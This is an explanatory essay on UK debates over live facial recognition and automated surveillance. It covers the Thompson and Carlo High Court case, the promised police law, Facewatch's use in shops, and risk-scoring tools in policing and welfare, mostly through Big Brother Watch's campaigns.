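The claimants accepted that live facial recognition was not unlawful in principle. They did not argue that the policy or any particular deployment was disproportionate, and did not rely on the equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups. According to the High Court's official summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), they also did not challenge the use of the cameras at major public events. Their barrister, Dan Squires, agreed that the police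 might be justified in using them to catch offenders at football stadiums.

Page, who teaches law at Birmingham, called the case "surprisingly narrow" in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026). The claimants feared that the Met would send the cameras disproportionately to areas where ethnic minorities live, so Page thought the failure to press the equality duty was a missed opportunity. The judges said Squires had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination.

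Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, who study the use of AI in policing, read the judgment as hinting at issues that others should litigate. They asked why nobody had challenged the laboratory tests the Met relies on, and who would check whether officers follow the policy on the street. The Met deletes each watchlist after use, so outsiders cannot work out afterwards how officers compiled it or whom the cameras missed.

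The narrow approach made some sense. The Court of Appeal had already rejected the proportionality argument in *Bridges*, and the High Court would have found it hard to depart from that ruling. But Squires, as Bridges's barrister, had won on excessive discretion. The claimants' decision to leave out the equality duty is harder to explain, since that argument had also succeeded in *Bridges*, though the Met could now point to tests that South Wales Police did not have in 2020.

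Thompson announced on the day of the judgment that he would appeal. Nine days later, in *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026), Big Brother Watch was still raising money for the appeal, and in mid-May Page said Thompson intended to appeal. Carlo said the appeal would seek to reserve the cameras for "the most serious cases". An argument about clarity is unlikely to achieve that, because if the Court of Appeal found the hotspot rules too vague, the Met could rewrite them more precisely and keep using the cameras to look for shoplifters.

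### Does Carlo want a ban?

*Face Off* called on public authorities in 2018 to stop using facial recognition with surveillance cameras. That demand rests on four arguments, and Carlo's evidence in the Thompson case shows how she has developed some of them.

One objection is that Parliament never approved the cameras. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complains that the technology has spread through police forces and businesses without any specific legislation. The High Court did not really answer this objection. It found the Met's policy clear enough to count as law, but the Met wrote that policy and can replace it, as it did in 2024, without a vote by elected representatives.

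Another objection is that the cameras check people whom nobody suspects of anything, which Carlo says treats the public "like a nation of suspects". The courts have given this objection little weight, because police delete unmatched faces almost immediately and have no interest in whose they were. Carlo's answer is that people may change their behaviour when they know the cameras are there. She was active in a republican group that organised a demonstration at the King's Coronation, but stayed away once the Met announced it would use facial recognition. She avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason.

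The Met did not dispute that this made her a victim for the purposes of a human-rights claim, and its own policy warns officers that the cameras may deter people from protesting. But one committed opponent's decision to stay at home shows only that the cameras can have this effect. Nobody in the case estimated how many other people stay away, and a judge or minister would need that figure to weigh the deterrent effect against arrests.

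Her fourth argument is that use of the technology expands once it is in place. She told the court that ordinary CCTV cameras could be upgraded to recognise faces, but the judges declined to speculate about this. North Tyneside council already runs watchlists across its CCTV cameras, and the Met has announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho.

Even so, Carlo no longer asks for a ban. In its consultation response, Big Brother Watch welcomed the chance to comment on a new legal framework and discussed when police should be allowed to use the technology and who should authorise it. After the judgment, the group said it was campaigning for "strict limits" and supported the responsible use of new technology in policing. It also wants forces to stop using the cameras until Parliament has legislated. Together these demands amount to a moratorium followed by tight regulation.

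This position is easier to defend in Parliament than a ban, but it weakens the argument of principle. If checking every face in a crowd is disproportionate in itself, it is still disproportionate when the police are looking for a murderer. Once Carlo accepts the scan in the most serious cases, she is arguing about where to draw the line. The Strasbourg court drew a similar line for bulk interception in 2021.

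### The case for regulated use

Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, thinks the greater danger is too much regulation, and after the judgment he urged Parliament to "enable, rather than over-regulate" the technology. He also said that the courts had confirmed the Met's approach, that the public supported it and that "It works", according to *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London*. But the judges had declined to say whether it works, calling that "another question" and not one for a court.

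Rowley argued in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing would fail if criminals could adopt new technology faster than the police. His best evidence is individual arrests, such as one in the Croydon pilot that led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender, as SC Media reported. Carlo's side has to accept that a moratorium would mean giving up arrests like that one until Parliament legislated.

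Ministers have been more willing than Rowley to concede that the law needs improving. When the policing minister, Sarah Jones, opened the consultation in December 2025, she acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about the state's power to process people's biometric data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025). But she wanted a clearer framework to support wider use.

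Several regulators and academics also favour use with rules. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supported police use, provided it was lawful, proportionate and transparent. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026), Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel, proposed an Act containing general rules and the main safeguards, with the details in secondary legislation so that ministers could update them as the technology changed. Gikay wanted the rules to depend on evidence and context. However, Parliament examines secondary legislation much less closely than Acts, and Carlo's argument is mostly about details such as which offences justify a scan.

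Oswald and colleagues disliked how both sides talked of victories and fights, and wanted an independent regulator that could intervene in what police do. This is close to what Carlo's group wants. It would also address a gap exposed by the court case, in which judges could read the Met's policy but nobody independent had checked whether the Met was following it.

### The promised law

The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. The Home Office had promised in its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) to respond within 12 weeks, but took nearly 38. In April, before it responded, Big Brother Watch said it was encouraging that the government would finally put a framework before Parliament, but alarming that it was also committed to a five-fold increase in the technology.

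The answer came on 4 November. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a specific law will require police use to be proportionate and "intelligence led". An independent watchdog will oversee current and future police technologies, and developers or forces will need to have the technologies independently tested for bias by age, sex and race. The police will have one legal code of practice and businesses, including shops, will have another. Page had argued in *Two cameras, two rules* for consistent standards across the police and businesses.

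The watchdog will not be able to switch off a force's cameras by itself, but in extreme cases it can take enforcement action that may end in a court injunction against the force.

Much depends on how the law defines "intelligence led". The Home Office says it means using facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". In 2019 Bridges's lawyers asked for a stricter test, a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought would be there, but the courts held that the Convention did not require it. The Home Office's test is much weaker because, with a watchlist as long as the Met's, an officer could honestly believe on any afternoon that someone on it might be in a busy place such as Oxford Circus.

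William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had called the reform a "once-in-a-generation opportunity". In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (Webster, 2026), he wanted a regulatory regime that would put principles such as necessity into practice. The November announcement left most of that work for later. The Home Office did not specify which offences would justify a deployment, how long a watchlist could be or whether anyone outside the police would have to approve it. It plans to write the police code in consultation with the watchdog, which does not exist yet. It also did not name the bill that would contain the law or give a date for it.

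Carlo would get the statute she has asked for, but not the pause or the limit to the most serious cases. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales while the law is written. The Home Office described the promised law as being about the police, but Harkness (2026) recounted in *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* that, on the day of the announcement, the Guardian and Liberty also reported Home Office plans to use live facial recognition in immigration enforcement, after a trial at the ferry port in Holyhead.

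## Facial recognition in shops and schools, and other automated surveillance

Carlo's campaign has always extended beyond the police. In August 2019 her group reported that a Sheffield shopping centre and a Liverpool museum had scanned visitors' faces, the museum during an exhibition about China's first emperor. She called this an "epidemic" and asked Parliament to ban the technology in public spaces, according to The Canary's *Warning over facial recognition 'epidemic' in the UK* (2019). The shopping centre's owner said it had run only a short trial with the police and had deleted the data. Several national chains now use live facial recognition every day, and most buy it from the company Facewatch.

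### How a shop's watchlist works

A shop that suspects someone of a crime can report them to Facewatch with a formal witness statement. Facewatch's *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy* sets the standard at reasonable suspicion, which requires no charge or conviction. Facewatch reviews the report and, if satisfied, keeps the person's face in its database for up to a year after the last reported incident. The limit is two years if the incident involved a weapon, an injury or a threat of either.

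Cameras send an image of the face of everyone who enters to Facewatch's servers, which compare it with the database. The company checks each match with a second algorithm and alerts the shop if the similarity is at least 99 per cent or if one of its analysts thinks the faces match. Shop staff then decide what to do. Facewatch immediately deletes the biometric data of customers who match nobody, but keeps their pictures for up to seven days so that a shop can report someone later.

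A shop can look up only the people it has reported itself. If someone reported by another shop walks in, the alert shows staff that person's picture, the type of offence and any warning about violence. In 2022 the system shared pictures with shops up to 8 miles away in London and up to 46 miles away in the countryside, according to Big Brother Watch (2022). One shop's accusation can therefore trigger alerts in most of the places where a person buys food.

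People often learn that they are on the list only when staff confront them. To contest the entry, they must ask Facewatch for their data and prove who they are. Warren Rajah, whom Sainsbury's staff wrongly removed from a London shop, had to send a photograph and a copy of his passport, according to Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error*. People can then ask the company to correct or erase the entry, and can complain to the ICO. Facewatch also removes an incident after an acquittal or a finding that no crime took place, but this doesn't help people whose cases never reached the police.

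### The Southern Co-op complaint

In July 2022 Carlo's group complained to the ICO about Southern Co-op, which had Facewatch cameras in 35 supermarkets. She called the system "Orwellian in the extreme" and said the chain was putting customers on secret watchlists "with no due process".

The regulator closed its investigation of Facewatch the following March. In its letter to the company, the ICO (2023) listed eight breaches of data-protection law, on matters including fairness, storage and children's rights. It also accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate reason to process people's faces. It decided to take no regulatory action after Facewatch described the changes it had made or would make. According to Biometric Update, an official later said the changes included more signs, fewer alerts and sharing information about fewer offenders.

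Big Brother Watch (2023) said the findings vindicated its complaint. They supported its argument but did not result from the complaint, because the ICO had told Facewatch about the breaches on 9 February 2022, five months before the group complained. Facewatch advertised the outcome as proof that it fully complied with the law, until the ICO denied having given "blanket approval" and asked the company to stop using its logo.

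### Mistakes, and who makes them

In 2024 Facewatch wrongly flagged a teenager, Sara, in a Home Bargains shop. Staff searched her bag, led her out and told her she was banned from every shop that used the system, according to a BBC report in the AI Incident Database. Facewatch later admitted the error. Big Brother Watch's *Private sector use of live facial recognition* (2026) says that both the software and the company's "super-recogniser", an employee who checks matches, mistook her for someone else.

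Facewatch claims to be 99.98 per cent accurate. It sent 516,739 alerts in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, according to Convenience Store. If the claim means that 2 alerts in 10,000 are wrong, the system made about 100 mistakes that year. Big Brother Watch heard from 21 innocent people over roughly the same period. This is compatible with the company's figure, since many others may not have contacted a campaign group.

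Facial recognition software can correctly match a face to a watchlist that the person should never have been on. Facewatch wrongly listed Danielle Horan, who was then twice accused of theft and told to leave shops. A former security guard said that shops had listed innocent people for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *The Guardian* (2026). An accuracy figure for the software would not count either kind of listing as an error.

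### Sainsbury's and the police link

Sainsbury's began using Facewatch in two shops in September 2025. The company's *Purpose in action* reported that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46 per cent there and that 92 per cent of offenders did not return. Two shops are too few to show much, and people who stay away may steal elsewhere. By July 2026 the chain was using Facewatch in more than 55 shops and planned to reach 200 by the end of the year. Big Brother Watch called this "shameful" and urged a boycott, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026).

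On 6 August staff at the East Dulwich branch refused to serve Matt Arnold, who was waiting at a checkout. Sainsbury's apologised and blamed "human error", while Facewatch said its technology was "not at fault", according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury's pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*. Carlo said serious mistakes were "inevitable" when a retailer checked so many people. The chain suspended the cameras in that shop, but they were back by October, according to Big Brother Watch. The pause was more likely a response to Arnold's case than to the boycott, and the wider expansion went ahead.

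Facewatch has also been building a direct link to the police, Facewatch Live, which it began rolling out in November 2026. The system can send officers people's pictures without those people knowing. In a Big Brother Watch statement (2026), Carlo said this gave people "no opportunity to defend" themselves. She expected officers to search thousands of shop photographs for matches to poor CCTV images, with little context or oversight. She accepted that "shoplifting needs law enforcement" but called the company's approach "cowboy policing".

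Facewatch replies that it targets prolific offenders, not ordinary shoppers. According to Asian Trader, the company says it warned shops almost 300,000 times in the first half of 2026 that a "known repeat offender" had come in. The Next Web's *UK shops are about to get a four-second line to the police* reports Facewatch's argument that these warnings let staff act before a theft or assault. Retailers put violence and abuse at around 2,000 incidents a day, according to GB News' *Sainsbury's rolls out facial recognition to more stores after crime falls sharply*. The shop workers' union USDAW has welcomed Sainsbury's efforts to protect staff.

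That is a better argument than the number of alerts, which measures visits by suspects, not crimes prevented. But retailers disagree about whether the cameras make staff safer. The Co-op Group, a separate business from Southern Co-op, told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that it had no plans to use live facial recognition. Its representative could not see what helpful action staff could take after an alert, and warned that confronting people could put staff at greater risk of violence.

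Tesco plans to use a different system, which searches recorded images, in 3,000 shops. Carlo criticised the plan as "privatised policing" in a statement from Big Brother Watch (2026) on 30 November. Her objection to checking everyone at the door applies less to this system, and Big Brother Watch accepts that retrospective searches may have a limited use in investigations if the rules are strict.

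Shops have more legal freedom than the police in deciding whom to look for. Page explains on the legal blog Inforrm that shops can use facial recognition against "unlawful acts", which include civil wrongs as well as crimes, and that some have used it to remove people who broke the rules of the premises. The government's promised code for businesses could limit this freedom.

### School canteens

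In October 2021 nine schools in North Ayrshire, in the west of Scotland, began letting pupils pay for lunch using facial recognition. The cameras compared pupils with a list of those enrolled in the scheme and were not used to look for suspects. Carlo objected that the schools were teaching children to accept an identity check for something as ordinary as a meal. The council said the system shortened queues and that 97 per cent of pupils or their parents had agreed to it.

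The council suspended the scheme within days, after the ICO made inquiries. Carlo, who wanted the scheme stopped, had criticised it in the press that week, but the ICO's intervention was the more direct cause of the suspension. In January 2023 the ICO concluded that the council had probably broken data-protection law, partly because it had not obtained valid consent. The ICO did not rule out facial recognition in schools.

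### Risk scores for suspects and benefit claimants

Carlo has also campaigned against systems that predict what people will do, starting with Durham Police's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Big Brother Watch investigated in 2018.

HART helped custody officers decide which suspects could join Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution. It predicted whether a suspect would commit a serious offence, only a less serious one, or none within two years. Checkpoint was for those predicted to commit only a less serious offence. Cambridge researchers built the tool from about 104,000 records of people taken into custody in Durham between 2008 and 2012. It used 34 pieces of information, mostly about past offending but also age, sex and postcode. Each of the model's 509 decision trees made a prediction, and the most common prediction became the result.

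One input came from Mosaic, a marketing product from the credit-reference company Experian that sorts households into types such as "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". The group objected that police were feeding crude stereotypes into decisions about people's liberty. Using postcodes was also a problem because police arrest more residents in areas they patrol heavily. A model trained on those arrests then rates the residents as riskier, which can justify more patrols.

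Durham Police later removed the Mosaic categories. The publicity may have helped, but the legal scholar Marion Oswald and co-authors from the force and Cambridge wrote in a 2018 paper that they already hoped to drop one of the tool's two postcode measures. The force has since stopped using HART. An officer always made the final decision, but a suspect had little chance of challenging a prediction that came from hundreds of decision trees.

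Big Brother Watch's *Poverty Panopticon* (2021) found similar scoring in the welfare system. Councils had given secret fraud-risk scores to about 540,000 people applying for housing benefit or council tax support. Other tools used data on 1.6 million social-housing tenants to predict who would fall behind with the rent. A high fraud score led the council to ask for more documents or make further checks, but did not itself stop a claim. Councils kept the criteria secret so that fraudsters could not get round them, but this also prevented honest applicants from finding out why they faced extra checks or whether the score treated some groups unfairly.

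Parliament has since approved much broader checks. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions require banks to check accounts that receive certain benefits for signs that the claimant may not qualify, such as savings of more than £16,000, the limit for universal credit. The power initially covers universal credit, employment and support allowance and pension credit. Banks may not pass on details of what people buy, and ministers say an official will always look into a case before deciding whether to change a payment.

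*Media*, Big Brother Watch's list of its press coverage, includes the group's complaint that the plan treated claimants as "suspects by default". By February 2025 more than 220,000 people had opposed the plan. The objection has force because banks must check accounts without any prior suspicion of the account holders. However, a savings limit is a published rule that claimants can understand and dispute, unlike the councils' fraud scores.

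The government's case for the legislation is that fraud and error cost about £9.5 billion in overpaid benefits in 2024–25. It expected the legislation to save £1.5 billion over five years. That is an average of £300 million a year, a substantial sum but only about 3 per cent of the annual loss. Campaigners had opposed an earlier version, but it failed only because the 2024 election ended the Conservative bill that contained it.

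### AI regulation and automated decisions

Carlo wants Parliament to pass specific laws on these technologies, but successive governments have mostly relied on existing laws. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply general principles such as safety, fairness and transparency to artificial intelligence. Ministers argued that rigid new legislation could hold back innovation and quickly become outdated.

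Big Brother Watch contrasts the UK's "unregulated approach" with the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits police use of live facial recognition except in the most serious cases and with a judge's authorisation. "Unregulated" is an exaggeration, because data-protection and equality law already apply in the UK, and human-rights law binds the police. In January 2026 Carlo went further, saying that the rest of Europe had banned private companies from using live facial recognition (Big Brother Watch, 2026). Her group wrote more cautiously in a briefing the next month that private use was "considered prohibited" but that national laws could make this explicit.

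The clearer difference is in enforcement. The Dutch regulator warned a supermarket that its facial recognition was disproportionate, and the Spanish regulator fined a chain about €2.5 million. Both applied the General Data Protection Regulation, which the UK largely kept after leaving the EU. The ICO found eight breaches at Facewatch but imposed no penalty. A stricter statute would therefore achieve little unless the regulator was willing to enforce it.

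The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened one of the inherited rules. Previously, an organisation generally could not let a computer alone make a decision with serious consequences for someone, such as refusing a loan, unless the person had explicitly consented, a contract required it or a law allowed it. The Act permits most such decisions if the organisation tells the person, lets them contest the outcome and provides a human review on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health and biometric data.

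Campaigners, including Carlo's group, called the Act a "weakening of our rights". They also objected to its "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers change parts of the law by regulation. Ministers replied that the safeguards protect people and that clearer rules will help organisations use automation productively. They expected the Act as a whole to add £10 billion to the economy over ten years.

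The safeguards are real, but they rely more on the person affected, who must realise that something has gone wrong and then challenge it. Even the old rule covered only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, which left a large gap. Facewatch says the rule does not apply to its system because shop staff review every alert. Sara was thrown out even though a trained reviewer and shop staff were there to check the algorithm's match.

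### Phones, speech and identity

Carlo makes the same objections in campaigns that have little to do with cameras. *Digital Strip Searches* (2019) described how police asked people who had reported rape to hand over the contents of their phones, and warned that prosecutors might drop the case if they refused. Police and prosecutors withdrew the consent forms in 2020, as Big Brother Watch had asked, but the group can claim only part of the credit because the withdrawal followed a legal challenge by two women, a Court of Appeal judgment and a critical ICO report.

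*Ministry of Truth* (2023) accused government units set up to counter disinformation of using secret criteria to record lawful criticism of Covid policy by MPs, academics and journalists. Ministers said the units looked for trends and did not monitor individuals. The government later renamed the main unit, but Big Brother Watch was still complaining about its work in August 2025.

Carlo's group opposes a power in the Online Safety Act 2023 to make companies scan private messages for child-abuse material, because it would mean checking everyone's messages to find a few offenders. It also objects that age checks make adults identify themselves to read lawful material, while ministers say the checks keep children away from harm. In 2022, the government dropped proposed duties on "legal but harmful" content for adults after criticism from many free-speech groups and Conservative MPs. In June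 2026, it went further on age restrictions by announcing a social media ban for under-16s.

Her group also campaigned against vaccine passports, arguing that this health check could become a general condition of entering public places. England required Covid passes at nightclubs and large events in December 2021 and dropped them the next month. The Omicron wave was receding by then and about 100 Conservative MPs had voted against the passes, so it is hard to say how much the campaign contributed to the decision.

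The group had more obvious influence on policy towards Chinese-made cameras. In February 2022 it published a survey showing how widely public bodies used equipment from Hikvision and Dahua, then helped organise parliamentary calls for a ban. That November ministers told government departments to stop installing such cameras at sensitive sites. The timing suggests the campaign helped, but ministers acted on national-security grounds and did not adopt the group's wider argument against surveillance.

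Digital ID is the largest of these campaigns and is still unresolved. In September 2025 the government announced a digital ID scheme that people would have to use to prove their right to work. Big Brother Watch warned of a "checkpoint Britain", and Carlo gave evidence to the Home Affairs Committee that November. The government dropped the requirement in January 2026, so workers could prove their status in other ways. By then nearly three million people had signed a petition against the scheme and opposition parties were also attacking it, so her group's effect cannot be isolated. Ministers kept the plan for a voluntary ID, and by May they had spent more than £650,000 advertising digital ID. The group still fears that police could search the ID photographs with facial recognition.
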